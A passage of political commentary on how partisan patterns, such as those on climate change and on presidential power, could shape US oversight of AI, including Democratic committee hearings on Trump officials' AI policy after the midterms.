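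The effects would depend largely on whether the parties' positions stayed fixed or changed with who was in power. Democrats have supported action on climate change whether or not they held the presidency. If AI oversight followed that pattern, Republicans would attack a Democratic government for regulating too much, and nobody would have a strong motive to notice where it had regulated too little.

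Pew's figures on trust look more like American attitudes to presidential power, which reverse when the White House changes hands. Under that pattern, each party would excuse its own government's failures, but the opposition would be eager to expose them. This seems the less dangerous form of partisanship, as long as the opposition can still obtain information and win elections.

Democrats will have an early chance to play this part, because the midterms gave them control of the congressional committees that can question Trump's officials about AI. Their supporters already distrust the government on AI, so hearings would need to reach Republicans. Republicans might dismiss the hearings as another attack on Trump, but that would be harder if Republican critics of the industry, such as Hawley, took part.
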